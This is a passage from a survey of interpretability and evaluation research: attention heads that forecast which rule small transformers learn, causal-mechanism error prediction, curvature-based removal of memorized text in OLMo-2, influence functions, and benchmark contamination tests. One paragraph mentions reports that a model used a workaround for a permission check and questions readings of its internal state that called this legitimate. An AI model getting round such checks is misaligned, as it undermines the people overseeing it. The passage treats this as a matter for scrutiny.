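| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | yes |
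| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject | no |
| `)(())(` | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | no |

Li and colleagues kept strings like the last two out of training and used 1,000 of them as a separate test. Such strings aren't rare, since a random shuffle of ten opening and ten closing parentheses is properly nested only one time in eleven. Each rule is a general procedure for its own question but only a heuristic for the other rule's question, and the training data give no reason to prefer either.

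### How the models split

All 270 models correctly judged at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds, but they differed widely on the disputed strings. Sixty-six models accepted every disputed string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and three of these rejected them all, as the nesting rule requires. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, two-layer models mostly leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied in which rule they leaned towards. Changing only the random starting parameters or the order of the training data could shift a model's score on the disputed strings by more than 90 percentage points.

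Li and colleagues think this supports the view that following a rule is all or nothing. The clusters are fairly clear, but many models fall between them. By their measure, only 53% of the models settled within 20 points of either rule.

A third group of eighteen models accepted the disputed strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected those that began with a closing one, so they accepted `())(()` and rejected `)(())(`. On familiar strings, this heuristic would score about 75%, because it accepts every properly nested string but also half of the strings that should fail. These models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so they can't have used the heuristic there. They evidently had a better method and did not apply it to unfamiliar strings.

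The first-symbol models score about 55% on the disputed strings under the nesting rule because about 55% of those strings begin with a closing parenthesis. The share is half among all shuffled strings, and removing the properly nested ones, which all begin with an opening parenthesis, raises it to about 55%. An evaluator who saw only the score might think such a model applies the nesting rule unreliably, but its answers are almost perfectly predictable.

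All eighteen models had one layer, and Li and colleagues had trained them without weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. The researchers suspect that a model learns the first-symbol rule early, later learns to suppress it on strings like those in training, and never learns to suppress it on other strings. Two observations support this explanation. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up counting, and one-layer models that ended up counting often passed through a stage in which they scored about 55% on the disputed strings. However, the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points in training, and had only the scores for the rest.

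### Reading the rule from attention

To see whether these models could be told apart without the disputed strings, Li and colleagues looked at where each attention head attends at the end of a string, when the model gives its answer. They looked for heads that separate the positions where the balance is negative, which they call violations, from the rest.

The string `())(((` is of a familiar kind, with too many openings. Its balance runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so the only violation is at the third symbol. A *violation-detecting* head attends most to that symbol. A *sign-matching* head attends to positions that resemble the last one. This string ends with a positive balance, so the head attends to the other five symbols. On `())())`, which ends with a negative balance, it would attend to the violations. The researchers counted a head as *hierarchical* if it separated violations from other positions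 on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

A model can do well in training without tracking nesting violations, because every training string that should fail has unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A head that tracks these violations therefore suggests that the model is computing something only the nesting rule requires.

The clue works fairly well. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar data rejected most of the disputed strings. Of all the models that rejected most of these strings, 68% had such a head. Part of this success was easy, since only 2% of two-layer models leaned clearly towards counting. The AUROC is a fairer measure. It is the chance that the predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On models not used to build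 the predictor, the hierarchical-head rule scored 0.85.

A predictor that used only how Li and colleagues had trained each model did even better, with an AUROC of 0.95, because the number of layers and the weight decay strongly influence which rule a model learns. But for a combination of layers and weight decay that was not in the predictor's training data, it scored 0.54, barely better than chance, while a predictor using the attention heads still scored 0.73. So the internal evidence was most useful for models trained with new combinations of settings, though it was also less accurate for them.

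### When disabling a head strengthens the rule

Li and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, by forcing every head in each model to attend equally to all earlier positions. In principle, a model could still apply the rule under this constraint. Equal attention produces an average, which is enough to tell whether closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to a given position, and a later layer can then check whether this happened at any position.

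Models with violation-detecting heads got worse at rejecting the disputed strings, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads got better. The sign-matching heads indicated the nesting rule but also interfered with it. This may be because every disputed string ends with a balance of zero, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions where nothing is wrong rather than to the evidence for rejecting the string.

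This reversal appears only when the researchers sort the heads by their behaviour on the disputed strings. When they sort them by behaviour on familiar strings, which is the only information a forecaster would have, flattening the attention tends to make nesting worse for both types. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the disputed ones. The case for a predictive head that works against its own rule is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The switching also means that a correct description of a head on familiar inputs may be wrong on others.

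Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even in models whose answers to the disputed strings changed greatly. Across models, the effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may have several circuits that can substitute for one another on familiar inputs but become unreliable on other inputs. Whatever the reason, if disabling a component does no harm on familiar questions, the model may still use it on unfamiliar ones. The same doubt applies to the faithfulness scores of arithmetic circuits, because they also come from a single kind of question.

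### Which verb to move

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In every training sentence these were the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

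All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences but again split on unfamiliar ones. This time the predictor was an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Fifty-nine models had one. Li and colleagues' percentages imply that 45 of those 59 favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, against 8 of the 20 models without such a head. The difference is real but modest, and guessing "main clause" for every model would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

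It is also unclear why the clue works. On familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to it could be tracking either the main clause or word order. Disabling these heads changed the models' preference on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. There was no reversal like the one seen with parentheses, but there was also no sign that the models needed the heads.

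### Predicting single answers in a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which answers a model would get wrong, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price falls within a given range. If the range is $2 to $7 and the item costs $5, a model that solves the problem properly has to establish that 5 is above 2 and below 7. Earlier work had used patching to find which parts of the model's internal state hold these two comparisons, the *causal variables* of the task. Huang and colleagues then asked whether the same internal states could be used to predict errors when they changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency sign.

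The first of their two methods, *counterfactual simulation*, also uses patching. They take the model's state for one comparison from the new question and copy it into several ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. If the answers to those questions then match what the comparison implies, the model has probably represented it properly, and its answer to the new question is probably right. If they don't, its answer to the new question is suspect.

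The second method, *value probing*, takes less compute. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the model's internal state. When the classifier's output doesn't clearly point to one value, they predict that the model will make an error.

They compared both with the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its answer, and with *correctness probes*, classifiers trained on past right and wrong answers to recognise an internal state that precedes an error. The table shows each method's AUROC on the price task, which is now the chance that the method ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

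| Method | Familiar questions | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first words of the answer | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Correctness probe on the last word of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variables | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The correctness probes are the best methods on familiar questions but among the worst after a change of currency, so an evaluator who chose a method by its performance on familiar questions would have chosen badly. Even a correctness probe on the causal variables loses most of its advantage. Counterfactual simulation is the most robust to the change, presumably because it checks whether the state still performs its function rather than whether it resembles the states behind earlier errors.

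Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten such changes to the five tasks, and it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. On one instruction-following task with lengthened inputs, the model's own confidence did better than either (0.93, against 0.86 for counterfactual simulation). Needing to know the mechanism first is a bigger restriction. For a broad test of academic knowledge, Huang and colleagues knew little except that all the questions were multiple choice, and on familiar questions their methods were no better than confidence.

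### Forecasts and causes

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict how it will behave. Li and colleagues found attention heads that predicted behaviour even though disabling them had no effect on that behaviour or strengthened it. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two groups set out to solve different problems.

Li and colleagues use only familiar data to predict which rule a model will follow, by comparing it with many similar models. Whatever in training leads a model to nest may also tend to produce hierarchical heads. If so, the heads help predict the rule even if the model does not use them to nest. Huang and colleagues predict whether a particular answer is right, and their methods need the model's internal state on the unfamiliar question. These methods can flag a doubtful answer once the question has been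 asked, but cannot identify in advance which kinds of question will cause trouble.

Whether a feature has to be a cause to be a good predictor is still disputed. For a population of similar models, it seems not to, although Li and colleagues weaken their own counterexample by noting that a failed ablation is poor evidence against a mechanism, since other circuits may compensate. For a single model facing changed inputs, Huang and colleagues have the better evidence that causes are safer predictors. They also found that being a cause isn't enough. Some early-layer states strongly affect the answer but barely predict errors, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its answer is right or wrong.

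The distinction matters most to someone who wants to change a model, because a feature can indicate a rule without producing it. A developer who tried to remove the nesting rule by disabling sign-matching heads could strengthen it instead. The distinction also affects who can use each method. Researchers can easily train hundreds of variants of a tiny network, but an evaluator of a frontier model usually has only that model and a few related ones, which is too few to establish what a given attention pattern normally indicates.

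### A memorizer that passes for an abstract learner

An internal or behavioural sign is also no evidence of a general rule if a lookup table shows it. A 2026 dispute about how language models learn verbs is a good example.

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tracked which words GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicted during training after phrases such as "gave … to the" and "went … to the". Verbs of giving are followed by words for people and institutions, and verbs of motion by words for places. The difference between these two classes emerged about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ from one another. For two other classes, both differences emerged together. A simple program that stored counts of the words found near each verb showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first and how individual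 verbs are used afterwards.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, repeated the test on simulated learners that can only memorize. Each learner keeps a separate tally for every verb and shares nothing between verbs, so it has no way to represent a class. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, its estimate of how likely a word is to follow a verb, after n observations of that verb, is

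(count of that word + k) / (n + 1000k)

The number k sets how much weight the learner gives to its starting assumption that all words are equally likely. If k is 0.001, a single observation of a word raises its estimated probability from 0.1% to 50%. If k is 1, the same observation raises it only to 0.2%.

With k at 0.1 or below, individual differences appeared first in about 98% or more of simulations. With k at 1, class differences appeared first in 70% and individual differences in 17%. The order changes with k because Jian and Manning used different rules to define the two kinds of difference. Classes count as distinct once verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other, even if the distances are tiny, but individual verbs count as distinct only once the distances between them pass a fixed size. In a cautious learner, all the distances stay small for a long time, so the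 class test is met first.

Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that the order of learning can't show whether GPT-2 memorizes, not that it does. Their simulations concern verbs during training and don't include circuits, so they don't directly undermine Li and colleagues' evidence from attention heads. But they do suggest that any proposed sign of a general procedure should be tested by looking for the same sign in a system known to lack one. Li and colleagues could run this test because they had dozens of models that counted parentheses, but a researcher with one large model often can't.

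### Turning mechanisms into a test

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use their understanding of a model to predict failures that existing tests miss, then build tests to check those predictions. Two other studies from 2026 show how hard it is to make this routine.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter model to turn English requests into database queries. A request might ask for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy" when the database calls these "website" and "backup". For one copy, every training example included the *schema*, which lists the database's real names. The other copy was trained without the schema and had to learn which names usually go with which requests.

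The model trained without the schema got 93.5% of the names right on new requests, and the model trained with it got 99.1%. Habibi and colleagues present these scores as a case where ordinary testing missed that only one model consults the schema. They propose testing the mechanism instead. Changing a name in the schema should change which answer the model prefers, and copying the internal state for the original name back into the altered run should undo at least 90% of that change. This should work at the same layer across examples. The schema-trained model passed on 76 of 100 pairs of prompts, and the other passed on 59.

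This is weak support for the method. A model that had never seen a schema in training passed the mechanism test more than half the time. The ordinary scores were also less alike than the name counts suggest. When the whole query had to be correct, the two models scored 72.1% and 94.0%, a wider gap than the mechanism test produced. Changing the input was simpler and more informative here than looking inside the models, because it separated them completely. When Habibi and colleagues took the schema away from the model that had trained with it, that model got no queries entirely right.

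In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on a much larger scale. Their system, CHIVE, collects odd behaviour from language models and looks for its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model gave the upper limit as about 9. The code named its inputs "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The model had relied on a heuristic about what the names usually mean instead of working through the arithmetic.

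Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers questions with known answers. They showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three tools for reading Gemma's internal state. The first answers questions about the state, the second describes it in ordinary language, and the third breaks it into labelled features.

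None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude's AUROC was 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Two other predictor models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, also did no better with the tools, and Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the ordinary-language descriptions.

The tools changed Claude's predictions, but made them worse about as often as better. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. xQc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions of Gemma's internal state were full of famous streamers, which led Claude to the wrong cause. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that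 changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read the model's state but not alter it, because altering it would come close to running the experiment that Claude was supposed to predict. So the result isn't evidence against counterfactual simulation, which depends on patching. Claude also didn't have a population of similar models to compare, whereas Li and colleagues did. CHIVE tests how much reading one model's internal state adds to a careful reading of its transcript, and on these fairly simple behaviours, reading the state added nothing measurable.

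Developers use such tools in a similar way. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. These reports sometimes use internal readings to claim, for instance, that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the workaround illegitimate, and reading the internal state doesn't establish that. They recommend treating these readings as only suggestive until an experiment changes the prompt or the internal state and confirms the cause.

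## Removing the weights that recite: the OLMo-2 experiment

Ablation can also show which of a model's abilities depend on the same parts. Researchers can delete the parts that a model needs to recite text, then see which other abilities disappear. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this with OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Its training data are public, so the researchers could search them for passages the model had memorized. They gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 48 tokens exactly.

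The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their paper, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, connects the experiment to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that developers might improve a model by removing some of its knowledge and keeping a "cognitive core".

### Steep for one passage, flat on average

A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. Training adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) until the loss is low, so most further changes make it worse. Some changes raise it sharply and others hardly at all. Call any fixed combination of changes to the weights a *direction*. The *curvature* in a direction measures how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move that way. For a small step of size ε in direction d, starting where the loss is lowest, the increase is roughly

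½ ε² dᵀHd

where H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

Earlier work had found high curvature around memorized examples, since a small change to the weights that store a passage word for word can ruin the recitation. Merullo and colleagues realised that averaging over many passages reverses this pattern. Suppose that each of 1,000 passages depends on its own direction in weight space, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest. The average curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 5 for any one passage, but if every passage needs it, the average is also 5. So the directions with the lowest average curvature should include those that serve single passages.

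Computing this average exactly is impossible for a large model. A weight matrix of 11,000 by 4,000 has 44 million weights, and its Hessian has almost 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. The researchers used a shortcut called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, which people originally developed to train networks faster. It needs only two things at each matrix: the numbers a that enter it, and the gradients g, which measure how much a change in each output would affect the loss. The approximation is

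curvature ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example, G and A together have about 137 million entries.

The eigenvectors of A are patterns in the matrix's input, and those of G are patterns in its output. Each pair of an input pattern v and an output pattern u defines one component of the weight matrix, and that component responds to v by producing u. The component's curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, λμ. It is high when the input pattern is common and the output pattern matters to the model's predictions.

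Merullo and colleagues estimated G and A from about 20 million tokens of training text. They ranked the components by curvature and kept the highest until these made up at least 60% of the total curvature. With five components of curvature 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, they would keep the first two and delete the other three. They edited only two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model.

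The ranking itself requires no list of memorized passages, but the researchers used such passages to choose which layers to edit, so the method still relies on some labels.

A test on image classifiers gives the cleanest evidence that the flat directions hold memorized items. The researchers trained a network on photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which it could only learn by memorizing. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of the randomly labeled photographs and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

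### What the edited model could still do

OLMo-2's exact recitation of training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations it fell to 16.1%. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept on each kind of task, with one example of each. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept | Example (before → after) |
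|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA alone: 78.0% → 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% → 3.4% |

The two TriviaQA results are a useful comparison because they come from the same collection of questions. The edited model could still find an answer in an article but was worse at recalling it from memory. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. Common facts may survive the edit better because so many passages depend on them that their directions stay curved on average.

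The high figures for logical reasoning can be misleading, because retained performance includes points a model could get by guessing. On a test of whether an argument is valid, the score fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, which counts as keeping 96% even though random guessing would score 50%. Other results are more convincing, such as the score on puzzles about who is telling the truth, which was 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better logic. In the example that Merullo and colleagues print of a Boolean answer the edit corrected, the edited model still wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true before reaching the right answer.

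The model did much worse on some other tasks from the same collection as the logic puzzles. Its score fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, and from 29.2% to 11.6%, about 40% of the original, on arithmetic with several steps. The damage seems to depend on whether a task requires exact calculation, regardless of how the test is labeled.

### Why lost arithmetic need not mean memorized sums

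One GSM8K problem shows how narrow the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps, finding 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited model answered 220.

Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that a model of this size had memorized its sums and that the edit deleted them. They also suggest that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. They say their results can't distinguish memorized or narrowly useful patterns from a precise structure like the dials described earlier.

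This caution is well founded because average curvature depends on how often the model uses a direction on the training text. Most tokens in ordinary text aren't answers to sums, so a general procedure for addition could look flat on average even if every sum depended on it. Measuring curvature on text full of arithmetic would help, because directions that serve all sums should then become steep, while directions that each store one sum should stay fairly flat.

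Balanced Subnet, a comparison method, gives another reason for doubt. It starts from a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to disable. It cut exact recitation of similar training passages to 6.0% but left the model with 61.0% on GSM8K, far above the curvature edit's 44.7%. So a model can stop reciting many passages without losing most of its arithmetic. However, Balanced Subnet had much less effect on the famous quotations, 60% of which the model still recited. When given the start of a memorized passage, the model often repeated the word "measure". That looks more like blocking particular recitations than removing a general capacity to recite.

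Curvature may not be essential for finding which weights to remove. The researchers also tried a simpler edit that ignores the training data and removes the components of a matrix with the smallest singular values. In the 7B model, it did about as well as the curvature edit, with 3.0% recitation on training passages and 17.5% on quotations. In a 1B model, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on quotations, with 27.7% recitation against 39.6% for the simpler edit.

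None of these edits guarantees that the memorized text is gone. Merullo and colleagues warn that it may resurface after further training. In a test that changed the prompt's position, the average exact match after the curvature edit rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

### Tracing answers to training documents

If a model has memorized sums, training documents containing those sums should have an unusual influence on its answers. Researchers can look for such links between the documents and the answers.

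A fairly simple way is to compare a model's output with word counts. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, took related phrases from questions and their answers, and counted how often both phrases occurred in the same training document. For a question phrase x and an answer phrase y, they calculated

(documents containing both x and y) / (occurrences of x)

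They then measured the rank correlation between these ratios and the probabilities the model gave to the answer phrases, which they call *distributional memorization*. It was strongest for TriviaQA, above 0.35, and grew with model size. It was weaker for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and wasn't statistically significant for translation or GSM8K.

This fits a division between recalling facts and working out answers, but the result for mathematics is weak evidence. Most of the experiments used the Pythia models, which answered under 5% of GSM8K questions correctly. The lack of a correlation in models that can barely do a task reveals little about how a competent model does it. A high correlation doesn't prove lookup either, since a model could also learn a useful rule better from more relevant text.

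Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a more direct method. They wanted to know how a model's answer would change if a given document had counted for more in training. Retraining the model for every document is out of the question, so they used *influence functions*, which estimate the change as

influence of document x = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

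Here ∇L(x) is how the loss on document x changes with the weights, and ∇f is how the log-probability of the model's answer changes with them. The Hessian H appears again because training on a document moves the weights further in flat directions than in steep ones. The researchers approximated H with a refined version of K-FAC.

Researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

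Documents that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type, even though the numbers differed. A set of questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this shared influence. Many of the most influential documents for the slope questions explained the method. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). With the smaller model, 16 of the 20 slope questions had at least one document among their top 100 that gave the procedure in code or mathematics. With the larger model, all 20 did.

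Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens, so the most influential answers might have been outside it. But for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, and the documents containing them weren't among the 500 most influential. The researchers reasonably think this makes retrieval less likely.

For the easiest sums, though, the test may miss memorization. The equation 7 − 4 = 3 appears in so many documents that no single one should have much influence, even if the model memorized the answer, whereas an obscure fact may appear in only a few documents, each with a large influence. The evidence for slopes is more persuasive because it includes documents that gave the procedure as well as a lack of documents that gave the answer. Even so, a model that learns from these documents may learn only a heuristic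 that covers the examples it has seen.

Ruis and colleagues didn't study fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies influence functions to worked solutions in mathematics and code from post-training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the importance of procedures by training models on abstract, rule-governed data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. This improves their later learning in several domains, which is evidence that exposure to procedures helps, but it doesn't identify the method behind any particular answer.

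### One direction for reasoning?

It would be much easier to tell recall from reasoning if a single internal measurement did it. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found one in four families of open-weight models. Their direction lies in the space of a model's internal states, whereas Merullo and colleagues' directions are combinations of changes to its weights. They calculated it as

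r = (average state on reasoning questions) − (average state on memory questions)

They recorded each state at the end of the question, just before the model began to answer. Reasoning questions mostly had a positive value along r and memory questions a negative one, across several subjects and in both English and Chinese.

Hong and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of r to their internal states. They shifted the states towards reasoning on reasoning questions and away from it on memory questions, using separate validation questions to choose the size of the shift. Scores rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test, by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points. Llama3-8B, for example, went from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K. So the direction affects performance, but that doesn't establish that it switches a model from recall to a general procedure.

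In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a training method called DiRL on this idea. DiRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It gives extra reward to varied answers on the reasoning side of the direction and reduces the reward for answers on the memory side. On one set of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 61.0% accuracy when trained with DiRL, compared with 53.0% when trained with the standard method.

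The share of answers on the reasoning side also rose, but the training rewarded this, so it isn't independent evidence of more reasoning. The gains on test questions are better evidence that the method helps, though they don't show why.

DiRL calculates the direction once, before training, and relies on it not changing. When Xia and colleagues recalculated it after training, it had turned by only 4.86 degrees in one model and 5.75 in the other. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a far larger change in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, where the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. A newly calculated direction still separated the two groups of questions perfectly.

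Both results can be right. Xia and colleagues measured the final layer of models they had trained themselves, while Nabi averaged over all 28 layers of a model trained by others with unknown settings. Nabi doesn't claim that a fixed direction is useless for training. But it is worth measuring the direction again after training before using the old one to interpret a model.

Nabi's other finding is stronger evidence against the idea of a recall detector. The direction separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions, but a classifier that used only word frequencies was right 96% of the time. The two sets use different words, so the direction may reflect their subject. Hong and colleagues' results across subjects and languages are evidence against an explanation based purely on wording, but their labels still describe the questions rather than the method a model used. A fairer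 test would compare the same kind of question when the model has memorized the answer and when it hasn't, as the experiment with randomly labelled photographs did.

The direction also conflicts with the spectrum that Merullo and colleagues found. Hong and colleagues treat GSM8K and sums such as (5 + 2) × 3 as reasoning, while in the OLMo-2 experiment arithmetic performance fell even more than factual recall. Both results can be right because the two methods measure different things, but a single scale from recall to reasoning can't fit both. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks may involve several dimensions, such as planning, symbolic manipulation and factual recall.

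### Who could use these methods

All these methods need more than a model's answers.

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Deleting low-curvature components | Weights, text resembling the training data, and some memorized passages for choosing layers |
| Comparing outputs with corpus counts | Probabilities of answers and a searchable copy of the training data |
| Influence functions | Weights, training data and a great deal of computing power |
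| Reading or steering along a direction | Internal states, which outsiders can usually get only by running the weights themselves |

Anyone with suitable hardware can apply all four methods to a fully open model such as OLMo-2. Many developers publish weights but not training data. Outsiders can still look for a direction in those models, and they could probably attempt the curvature edit with substitute text and famous quotations. But they can't count phrases in the training corpus or calculate the influence of its documents.

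If a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights and data private, only the company and the people it admits can use these methods in full. Ruis and colleagues could study Command R because several of them worked at Cohere. Even so, they ranked only a sample of the training data, because ranking all of it for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining the model. The largest model in any of these studies has 35 billion parameters, so we don't know how well the methods work on frontier models. An outside evaluator who can only send questions and read answers has to choose questions for which recall, heuristics and a general procedure would give different answers.

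## Mathematics: altered questions, fresh questions and unsolved ones

Anyone who can send questions to a model can write new ones as hard as those in a published test, alter the published ones, or pose problems that nobody has solved. Fresh questions show how much a model's score depends on having seen the test. Altered questions can show more, because a wrong answer may reveal what the model did instead of solving the problem. A correct answer to an unsolved problem can't have come from an answer key. Researchers have tried all three in mathematics, where answers are fairly easy to check.

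### Fresh questions of the same difficulty

OpenAI published GSM8K, its set of grade-school word problems, in 2021. Since then, the questions, answers and close variants could have entered models' training data, a problem called *training contamination*. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this contamination with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that they kept private.

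The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than those in GSM8K. The writers, who worked without AI, each saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and wrote a new one that took as many. Another person then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team dropped 170 more to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K, since large numbers are harder for models.

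Zhang and colleagues also used people to test how closely the new problems match GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group, working for 15 minutes on each set, solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. The new problems may be slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on them.

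The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on both sets. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right. The gap can understate memorization, because a model may have stored an answer that it could also have worked out.

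If a model has memorized GSM8K, it should find the text of the test unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this for each model with the average log-probability per character,

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where the xᵢ are the tokens of a test problem and c is its length in characters. Models that found GSM8K more predictable tended to have a larger gap between the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

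That correlation is modest, and some models don't fit it. One of the models with the largest gaps, a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and had a few of its problems in their training data, but showed almost no gap. So a model's score can be inflated even if the test wasn't in its training data, and including some of the test problems may raise the score very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also inflate scores indirectly, by collecting training data that resemble the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

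A good score on GSM1k, as on other unseen questions, is strong evidence against lookup but not against heuristics, because a heuristic that works on GSM8K should work on GSM1k too.

### One question in several versions

A *perturbed test* is a known question altered so that a memorized answer is no longer right or the surface details are no longer familiar. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also tested questions with an added clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer.

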